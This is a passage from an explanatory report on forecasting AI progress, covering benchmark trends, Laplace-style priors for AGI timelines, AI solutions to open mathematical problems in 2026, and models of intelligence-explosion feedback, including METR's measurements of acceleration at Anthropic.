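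Mowshowitz says that with the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, and an unchanged pace otherwise. The unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain because they continue along the steeper line. Later evidence like this can separate a trend break from a jump, but the public did not have it. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) says that METR thought AI itself probably drove much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the argument.

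### Why averages look smooth

An index can rise smoothly even when its parts progress very unevenly, as a whole economy can. Suppose an index averages 40 skills, and each goes from 0 to 100 in a single jump at a random moment within four years. Each jump moves the index by only 2.5 points. The index gains 25 points a year on average, and the gain in any given year is usually within about seven points of that.

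Averaging smooths out jumps only if they are independent. If one new training method raised ten of the skills on the same day, the index would gain a year's progress overnight. A smooth line is therefore good evidence against sudden gains across many abilities at once, but only weak evidence against a sudden gain in one, such as finding security flaws. Epoch's index is more complicated than a plain average, but combining benchmarks smooths it in much the same way. METR's horizon, which pools 228 tasks, is also smoother than success on any one of them.

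### How forecasts have scored

Forecasters predicted AI benchmark results for the end of 2025 fairly well in a survey that Epoch AI scored. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasts were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. Models beat the forecasts on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, with 72.6% against a forecast of 60%, and on the cybersecurity test Cybench, with 82% against 62%.

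Some forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that there had seemed to be reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about every 185 days in 2024, but even a large expansion of training had not produced a very large jump.

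Forecasts for 2026 mostly erred the other way, by underestimating progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports Cotra's mid-January median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, after Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too conservative. Todd's review of recent forecasts found that the public and professional forecasters missed by the most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had been more bullish than most but forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

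Whether that miss reflects a jump depends on the scale and the starting point. The best score at the time of Epoch's survey was 2%, or 24% after OpenAI's o3. If the score had kept rising in log-odds at its 2025 pace, from 2% to 40.7%, it would have been about 89% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Starting from 24% instead, the projection is about 54%, and reaching 94% would have taken a nearly sixfold acceleration. If Todd's forecast covered the same problems as Epoch's survey, models had already passed the forecast score by the end of 2025, a year early.

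A steeper trend explains other forecasting misses better than a jump does. Professional forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue comes from many customers, so a single technical advance rarely makes it jump. Cotra's forecast was also somewhat cautious, since the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours and Cotra raised that only to 24. Doubling every 109 days, the pace since 2024 on METR's old tasks, would have given about 60 hours by the end of the year.

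Overconfidence makes such misses look more surprising than they should. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked people various questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answers. For a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no single answer could fall within more than half of them. Expert errors can also run in one direction for a long time. Farmer and Lafond point out that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

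Forecasts of mathematics scores, time horizons and revenue all depend on the general pace of AI progress, so one acceleration would make them all too low. A dozen such misses may therefore provide little more evidence than a single miss.

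## Waiting times for a first success: open mathematical problems and general AI

Extrapolating a trend requires a measure of intermediate progress. For the first proof of a conjecture or the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a forecaster may have only a count of years without success. The observed yearly success rate is then zero, which is a bad forecast because the rate is zero before every first success.

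### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a better estimate of the chance of success after N years of failure. Suppose every year has the same unknown chance *p* of success, and the forecaster initially treats all values of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For a given *p*, the chance of N failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^N, which averages 1/(N + 1) over all values of *p*. The chance of N + 1 failures averages 1/(N + 2). Dividing the second average by the first gives the chance that the next year also fails, (N + 1)/(N + 2). The chance of success next year is therefore 1/(N + 2), and the chance of success within the next k years is k/(N + k + 1).

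AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives a probability of 1/72, or 1.4%, that AGI arrives in the next year and 10/81, or 12%, that it arrives in the next ten. Each further year without AGI lowers the estimate slightly, even though *p* is constant, because it makes high values of *p* less plausible.

Laplace's rule can give conflicting forecasts when it is unclear what counts as one trial. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%.

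A model in continuous time shows where the disagreement comes from. Let successes arrive as a Poisson process with an unknown rate λ, and let a gamma distribution describe the forecaster's initial beliefs about λ. Its density is proportional to λ^(*a* − 1) × e^(−*b*λ), which is roughly what someone would believe after seeing *a* successes in *b* years. Forecasters call these virtual successes and virtual years. At rate λ, the chance of no success in T years is e^(−λT). Multiplying the density by this chance gives another gamma distribution, with *b* + T in place of *b*. Averaging e^(−λt) over the new distribution gives the chance of no success in the next t years:

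((*b* + T)/(*b* + T + t))^*a*

Laplace's rule assumes one virtual success in one virtual trial. One seismologist's trial lasts a decade and the other's lasts a year, so their initial expected rates differed by a factor of ten. Sevilla and Erdil's time-invariant rule keeps the virtual success but sets *b* to zero, so the chance of success within t years is t/(T + t), whatever the unit of time. This gives a 50% chance for the earthquake and a 12.5% chance of AGI within ten years.

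The number of virtual successes matters more. With half a virtual success the ten-year chance of AGI is 6.5%, and with two it is 23%. Real successes would soon outweigh this choice. From three large earthquakes in Chile, Sevilla and Erdil's approach gives a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule in monthly steps gives 76%. With 14 earthquakes since 1906, their approach gives 56% and Laplace's rule in yearly steps gives 60%. For an event that has never happened, doubling the number of virtual successes roughly doubles a short-range forecast, however long the wait has been. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule will overestimate the probability where there is good reason to expect a long wait.

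The time-invariant formula also implies the Lindy rule, that the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to last. The chance that something that has lasted T years will end within the next t years is t/(T + t), so it has an even chance of lasting another T years. The same formula applies to the wait for the next record in independent search. For AGI, the median date would be 2096, with a 10% chance that the wait lasts more than another 630 years. A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* objects that the number of people interested in the date of AGI grows as AGI approaches. If that number grows exponentially, half of these people live within one doubling time of AGI's arrival. If it doubles every ten years, the median wait is ten years instead of 70.

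### Davidson's forecasts for AGI

The best-known attempt to turn this reasoning into AGI forecasts is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) by Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since received only yearly figures on AI researchers and computing power, plus the news that AGI does not yet exist. Using Laplace's rule, this person would have estimated in 2020 that AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036. Davidson thought this much too high, because the rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* makes the same objection for unprecedented events in general.

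Davidson's framework replaces the 50% with a chosen first-trial probability. It also has the forecaster choose the number of virtual successes, the start date and what counts as a trial. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, the chance of success within k trials after N failures is

k/(X − 1 + N + k).

Laplace's rule is the case where X is 2. The table applies the formula at the end of 2026, assuming AGI in Davidson's sense still does not exist. The last two rows use the time-invariant rule, and the growth rates and number of doublings are invented for illustration.

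| Exposure | First-trial probability | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since 1956 | 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.4% | 12% |
| Years since 2000 | 1/2 | 3.6% | 27% |
| Years since 2012 | 1/2 | 6.3% | 40% |
| Years since 1956 | 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| Years since 1956 | 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Years since 1956 | 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Doublings of computing power, 40 so far and two a year | 1/2 | 4.7% | 33% |
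| Total researcher-years, growing 10% a year | None needed | 9% | 61% |
| Total computing power, quadrupling every year | None needed | 75% | Over 99.99% |

The final row assumes that every unit of computing power has the same chance of producing AGI, so success always seems imminent when computing power grows this fast. Davidson avoids this by counting a fixed percentage increase in researcher-years or computing power as one trial. That is more sensible, but it is still a guess about how research effort leads to discoveries.

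To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson asked what chance he would have given to other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and to developments that transformed work and society. He favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for a calendar year. These are his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, made in 2021:

| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
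|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He put the overall probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). For the central case, he chose starting weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three kinds of trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted that AGI would not arrive by 2020.

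The record of failure has little effect on these numbers. If the yearly chance starts at 1/300, the 64 years without success up to 2020 lower it only to 1/364. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mostly on an initial belief that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

### Are the attempts independent trials?

A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's framework, accepted a series of trials as a rough model but argued that "first trial" is too unclear to have a probability, and called the resulting prior useless. Early failures can also provide almost no evidence about later attempts. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have tried for centuries without making a light bulb, because the materials and the theory of electricity did not exist, but by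 the late nineteenth century success was close to inevitable. A model of independent trials better fits a short final search, such as Thomas Edison's tests of one filament material after another.

Davidson accepts that AI research is not a series of independent trials, but argues that the formula can describe beliefs about the total time, labour or computing power that AGI will need without assuming any trials. He also tried models in which researchers must reach several goals, in parallel or in sequence. These lowered the chance of AGI in the first decades but gave similar estimates for 2036, because they left open how many goals researchers had reached by 2020. His defence of the mathematics is adequate, but it does not help a forecaster choose the first-trial probability, and that choice alone moves his calendar-year estimate from 1% to 9%.

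The 2021 figures now look much too low as forecasts. Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, if developers do not slow down, is nearly twice the top of Davidson's range for AGI within sixteen years. The calendar-year calculation has moved the wrong way. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, it gave a 4.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 when calculated at the end of 2020, but gives 2.6% at the end of 2026, because it counts the six years between as failures. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for people to adjust with other evidence, and AI systems themselves now provide far stronger evidence than a count of years can.

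### How long conjectures take

Unlike AGI, mathematics has a long list of similar problems with known waiting times. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists examples ranging from eight years for the Adams conjecture (1963–1971) to 78 for the Heawood conjecture (1890–1968).

Counting only solved problems would make the typical wait look too short, since the hardest are still open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, an AI Impacts study, Bergal accounts for open problems by applying a Kaplan–Meier estimator to conjectures that Wikipedia mentions. At each age when a conjecture was solved, the estimator takes all those that had reached that age unsolved and calculates the fraction that stayed open. Multiplying these fractions up to a given age estimates the share of conjectures still open at that age. A conjecture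 that is 30 years old and still open counts up to age 30 and then drops out. The result closely fits a constant arrival rate with a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of a solution each year. Bergal warns of several biases, including that people may remember old conjectures more often if someone solved them.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of which had been solved. The constant rate that best fit their data was 1% a year. At that rate the average wait is 100 years but the half-life is 69 years, so the gap between the two studies' results is larger than it looks from their round numbers.

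Hisano and Sornette doubted that the data could support any firm conclusion. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. At that rate, mathematicians a century ago posed only about 14% as many conjectures a year as they do now, so few problems are old enough to show a long wait. The list also seemed to be missing many problems solved within a few decades, because a conjecture tends to become famous by resisting proof. They simulated conjectures with four distributions of waiting times and found that they had too little data to tell which was best. They chose the constant rate because it was the simplest.

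Hisano and Sornette then estimated a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem by 2024. The problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist*, based on 18 solved problems, was about 50%. Hisano and Sornette say that they allowed for the growing number of mathematicians, but they do not show the calculation. Their 41% equals 1 − e^(−0.01 × 53), the chance that a problem posed in 1971 is solved within 53 years at a constant rate of 1% a year. But the problem was still unsolved in 2012, and the same rate gives only an 11% chance of a solution in the remaining 12 years.

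The problem was still open in September 2026. That month, after progress on another famous problem, a reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) asked why people should still not expect a proof soon.

### The proofs of 2026

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which have become a common test for AI. Terence Tao, also a mathematician, confirmed the first solution that an AI found on its own on 4 January 2026, according to The Decoder. AI attempts at Erdős problems then succeeded only 1–2% of the time, mostly on easier ones. Some "solutions" were not new, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of a problem that had appeared in a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) quoted Tao's description of "scattered successes among a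 big sea of unreported failures".

On 1 August, OpenAI released an unreleased model's solutions to ten open problems, all with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, using millions of dollars' worth of computing. On 6 October it released hundreds more results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fell into 372 groups and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems.

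The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, followed on 20 November. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes how Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Several independent programs had checked the proof.

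One famous proof in 2026 would have been consistent with a constant rate, since at 1% a year about 19% of conjectures remain open after 167 years. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and by the end of 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them. That is one success in about 150 problem-years, or 0.7% a year, which agrees well with the older studies. Mathematicians then solved two more within three months, which is much harder to explain with a constant rate. If each of the six remaining problems had a steady 1% chance a year, the probability of two or more solutions in one year would be about one in 700. This calculation exaggerates the surprise because the seven problems were chosen for it after the event, but less famous problems show the same change.

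*Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) counts 1,221 Erdős problems, of which 576 were resolved by 17 October 2026, 224 more than in the first snapshot in September 2025. Some of the 224 were probably old solutions only recently noticed, or new entries in the database. Even if only half were new, people and machines solved about 15% of the open problems in 13 months. The count also lags. It showed no net change for October, although Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's release that month solved many of the problems in its own Erdős benchmark.

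### What changed in the rate

Part of the increase came from more attempts. At a success rate of 1%, trying 4,000 problems should produce about 40 solutions even if ability does not improve. Attempts also became easier to make. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result in the October release took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. Tao pointed out that models are good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones that people find too tedious to try. A problem that had been open for 40 years may have received only a few weeks of serious work, in which case its age is weak evidence of its difficulty.

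Better models also contributed, but success rates are a rough guide to how much, because the sets of problems are so different.

| Test | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's agent Aletheia, Erdős problems | 700 | 4 (0.6%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, Erdős problems chosen for difficulty | 68 | 2 (3%) |
| OpenAI's October release | About 4,000 | 372 groups of results (9%) |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, conjectures it chose itself | 87 | 9 (10%) |
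| Best result on conjectures about integer sequences | 100 | 41 (41%) |

The second row comes from *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the cleanest of these comparisons because its designers fixed the problems in advance and gave every model the same budget of $300 per problem. The newest model solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. If all five had been equally able, there would have been a 4% chance that both solutions came from the newest. This is some evidence that ability improved, but two solutions are very few. The last row comes from *OEIS Open* (2026), which allowed $200 per conjecture. Its rate is much higher mainly because its problems are easier.

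The rate of successes can change because of a common cause or because of contagion, where one success makes others more likely. The lists of basic innovations were not enough to tell which was responsible. There are signs of both in the proofs of 2026. New models raised the success rate in unrelated branches of mathematics at the same time, which suggests a common cause. Quanta Magazine (2026) also reports that techniques related to one earlier result were used to solve other important problems within days, which suggests contagion.

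*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of 110 recently solved open problems, gives an idea of how large the common cause was. According to the published solutions, AI supplied the key mathematics in 55 of them. It did so in 41 of the 76 problems with evidence of a solution after June 2026 (54%), compared with 14 of the other 34 (41%). This is a modest increase, but the sample depends on which solutions the compilers could find.

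The half-life of 117 years reflected what human mathematicians could do, given their numbers and tools, so nobody could have used it to predict the effect of a new kind of solver. Tests of AI gave the warning signs. OpenAI's model had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had its first successes on Erdős problems months before the most famous proofs.

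### From conjectures to AGI

The proofs weaken the case for low AGI probability estimates that rest on 70 years of failure. If a new method can solve a problem that resisted mathematicians for 167 years, earlier failures with other methods are poor evidence about attempts with current ones. But the proofs do not show when AGI will arrive. Forecasters could track the share of successful attempts in mathematics because it has thousands of separate problems and a computer can check each success. AGI is a single target with a disputed definition, and a failed attempt at it does not leave a similar record.

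Proving theorems is also only part of a mathematician's work. *FrontierMath Erdős* stresses that its test measures problem solving, not problem finding, and quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt's view that discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Judging one's own chances of solving a problem is another skill. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra selected conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It solved nine of the 87 that were clear and still open, though its estimates implied at least 43 solutions.

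A forecaster could respond to the proofs by counting time from January 2026, on the grounds that AI research entered a new period then. After one year without AGI, the time-invariant rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the next year and 91% in the next ten. Davidson's formula with a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 9% for the next ten. One year is too little evidence to choose between them, so nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the choice of prior.

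## Estimating the chance of a large AI jump

Forecasting a large jump in AI requires combining the rate at which breakthroughs arrive with the distribution of their sizes. Nobody has measured either for AI as a whole, so the rates and exponents used here are illustrative, but they still show which assumptions matter most.

### Timing and size in one formula

Suppose AI produces four breakthroughs a year as a Poisson process, counting every advance above some fixed minimum size. On average, 12 arrive in three years. Suppose also that their sizes follow a power law with tail exponent *a*, so each has a chance of 10^(−*a*) of being at least ten times the minimum size. These large advances form a slower Poisson process of their own, and the chance of at least one in three years is

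1 − exp(−12 × 10^(−*a*)).

| Tail exponent | Expected number of ten-times advances | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 91% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 70% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.012 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.0012 | 0.1% |

The top row uses an exponent typical of what Silverberg and Verspagen found for the monetary value of patents, and the bottom row uses one typical of what they found for patent citations. The choice between these measures can therefore change the estimated chance from near certainty to one in a thousand. The arrival rate matters much less. With an exponent of 2, doubling the rate to eight breakthroughs a year raises the chance from 11% to 21%. Lowering the exponent to 1.7 instead has the same effect.

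The formula works only if the breakthrough rate and the size multiple use the same minimum size. If the forecaster doubles the minimum and the exponent is 2, the rate falls from four breakthroughs a year to one, and the same large advance is now five times the minimum. The expected number is 3 × 5^(−2) = 0.12, as before. Combining the old rate of four a year with the new multiple of five would give a chance of 38% instead of 11%.

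An advance of ten times the minimum size would be worth at most 15 months of progress. With an exponent of 2, the average breakthrough is twice the minimum size, so four breakthroughs a year add eight minimum sizes on average. A jump of ten years' progress, which AI Impacts would call moderate, would have to be at least 80 times the minimum size. The chance of one within three years is about 0.2%.

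Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a recent jump on this scale, between Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose by about eight points, a gain that had previously taken roughly six months, or 8.6 months by another calculation. In the illustration, that is four to six times the minimum size, and the chance of at least one advance that large in three years is about 31% to 53%. A jump like this one is therefore weak evidence of an especially heavy tail.

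### What thirty breakthroughs reveal

Suppose a forecaster has measured 30 AI breakthroughs and, using the standard method for patents, estimates an exponent of 2. The standard error is 2/√30, or 0.37, so the 95% range is about 1.3 to 2.7. The chance of a tenfold advance within three years is then between 2% and 46%.

Averaging over the possible exponents, weighted by how well each fits the 30 sizes, gives a chance of 13–15%, depending on the forecaster's starting beliefs. This is higher than the 11% for an exponent of exactly 2, because low exponents raise the average more than high ones lower it. With 500 breakthroughs, the range would narrow to 8–16%, but at four a year, collecting them would take 125 years. Lowering the threshold would supply more data sooner, but the estimate would then depend on the assumption that small advances follow the same curve as large ones.

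### Clustered arrivals

The formula also assumes a constant arrival rate. If the rate varies, the chance of at least one large advance can fall even though the expected number stays the same. Suppose the forecaster does not know the rate for the next three years and describes it with an exponential distribution, which makes low rates the most likely and very high rates rare. The table compares this case with a constant rate when the expected number of large advances is 1.2, the value for an exponent of 1.

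| Number of large advances in three years | Constant rate | Exponentially distributed rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 70% | 55% |
| At least 2 | 34% | 30% |
| At least 3 | 12% | 16% |
| At least 4 | 3% | 9% |
| At least 5 | 0.8% | 5% |

If arrivals cluster, the chance of at least one large advance falls slightly, but the chance of two or more rises. With an exponent of 2, the chance of at least one goes from 11.3% to 10.7%, and the chance of two or more goes from 0.7% to 1.1%.

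### When advances set off others

In a self-exciting process, each advance triggers *b* others on average. If *b* is less than 1, an advance from outside the process leads to an average of 1/(1 − *b*) advances in total, including itself. If *b* is 1 or more, the average total is infinite.

A three-year forecast also depends on how long an advance takes to trigger the next. The table assumes four outside advances a year, an exponent of 2 and a process that starts with no earlier advances.

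| *b* | Eventual total per outside advance | Expected in three years, average delay one year | Expected in three years, average delay one month | Chance of a ten-times advance, delay one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 23 | 16% |
| 1 | No finite average | 30 | 228 | 25% |
| 1.5 | No finite average | 60 | About 130 million | 42% |

The figure of 130 million is a sign that the model has broken down, since researchers would run out of ideas or computing power long before reaching it. With a delay of one year, though, even a process above the threshold produces only five times as many advances in three years as one without feedback. Feedback in this model doesn't change the size of each advance, so it raises the chance of a large one only by producing more advances.

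A chain of advances can also die out when the process is just above the threshold. If *b* is 1.2 and the number of advances that each one triggers follows a Poisson distribution, about 31% of outside advances start a chain that never ends.

### The strength of feedback in AI research

Research on AI usually measures feedback with models of smooth growth rather than separate events. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose AGI forecasts were based on first-trial probabilities, published *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with the research group Forethought. In their model, feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, so the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development could produce much better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

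Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work through a version of this model. If A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort, then

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ.

Here λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues assume that once AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to A. Progress then speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

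The calculation uses estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three subfields of AI, with central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and progress is then more than ten times as fast as today. The nine doublings would take 40 months if r were exactly 1, and more than six years if r were 0.8 with the same β.

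The data do not show whether r is above or below 1. The 90% interval for one subfield runs from 0.38 to 2.7, and for another from 0.73 to 2.1. Chan and colleagues add that computing power was growing rapidly in the period behind these estimates, so some of the gains credited to software may depend on it, which would make the estimates of r too high. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training run, could make them too low. A separate forecast shared on a discussion forum put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and gave about a 60% chance that progress would keep accelerating after an initial speed-up.

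In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the feedback under today's partial automation. In their calculation, multiplying the efficiency of AI algorithms by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index, and efficiency grows about as fast as research effort in the long run. One extra point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15% to bring about another. At that level, *b* is 1 and progress keeps accelerating without more people or chips.

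The gain so far seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to researchers was close to zero. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a *b* of about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is growing.

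Self-reports are a weak basis for either number. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing. By autumn, staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from internal models (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). If those models scored eight points above Opus 4.8, a figure invented for this example, the average gain would be only 10% a point. But a rise from four times to 12 times within those eight points would be 14% a point, close to the threshold.

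### Measurements at Anthropic

The best direct measurement comes from METR, which found that Anthropic's capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

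METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from growing over the next year. The measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

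Anthropic's own estimate was only slightly lower. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had read the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold, but that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

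A doubled pace could come from feedback above or below the threshold. In the illustration, the average pace in the first year is 1.8 times the original if *b* is 0.5 with a one-month delay, and 1.9 times if *b* is 1.5 with a one-year delay. Both are well within METR's interval. In the second year, the average pace would be 2.0 times the original in the first case and 4.4 times in the second, so another year of data could distinguish them if conditions stayed the same.

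Researchers inside the companies can also track how much work AI takes over. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for research work that AI did while people supervised it only at a high level. Its share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% by August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up its own development, so evidence has to come from inside the companies.

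### Computing power as a limit

Critics of the explosion argument point out that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power. In its baseline model, the two are strong substitutes, so feedback could continue without more chips. In an alternative model, where experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions, so extra labour alone adds almost nothing. The paper's data on computing power and wages were too limited to show which model is right.

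Suppose AI makes researchers ten times as productive while computing power stays the same. If labour and computing power matter equally and can partly replace each other, research becomes about three times (√10) as fast. If they are needed in fixed proportions, research doesn't speed up. *b* could be high in the first case and close to zero in the second.

Cotra assumes the first case. Because training compute also drives capabilities, doubling their overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. By the square-root rule, labour must then become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to about ten to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that five times is enough. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it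 observed, or about 40 times if that uplift was fourfold.

If METR is right that AI caused most of a near-doubling in the pace of progress, progress can't currently require computing power and labour in fixed proportions. That would be evidence against the strictest form of the bottleneck, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, and a limit could still take effect later. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt.

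Newer models do not necessarily resolve the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between software improvements that let more AI researchers run on the same chips and those that let them do tasks that only people could do before. But it leaves out shortages of training and experimental compute, so it can't show whether such shortages would prevent an intelligence explosion.

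Dwarkesh Patel, a long-time sceptic of an explosion, also expects a shortage of data from human experts to slow AI down. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he describes the scenario under debate as six years of progress in the first year after AGI. Even if all of that progress came from one advance, it would be a discontinuity of only five years by AI Impacts' measure, but its effects could still be enormous.

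### Experts' probabilities

Some experts have estimated the chance of a jump directly. One participant in a forum discussion gave about a 10% chance that a single algorithmic breakthrough would lead, over about a month, from AI well below the "very powerful" level to very powerful AI. They gave about 40% to a slower version, in which very powerful AI arrives while a new approach less than a year old is making progress much faster. The lower estimate is based on an argument like Christiano's, that a worse version of a new method usually comes first. For example, OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning models by November 2023, long before it released one. Companies also test ideas at small scale first, though their occasional large training runs can make progress jumpier.

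In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what would happen within two years of machines matching people at all tasks. The median answers were a 10% chance that AI would by then be vastly better than people at everything and a 20% chance of explosive technological progress. The middle half of answers ranged from 1% to 25% on the first question and from 5% to 50% on the second. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), also by Grace and colleagues, found the same medians. The median chance of explosive progress within 30 years of machines matching people was 80%, so the researchers' doubts were mostly about how soon it would come.

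These forecasts and two more recent ones that Cunningham and colleagues report are about different events:

| Forecast | Who | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A month-long breakthrough leads to very powerful AI | Forum participant | About 10% |
| A new approach speeds up progress as very powerful AI arrives | Forum participant | About 40% |
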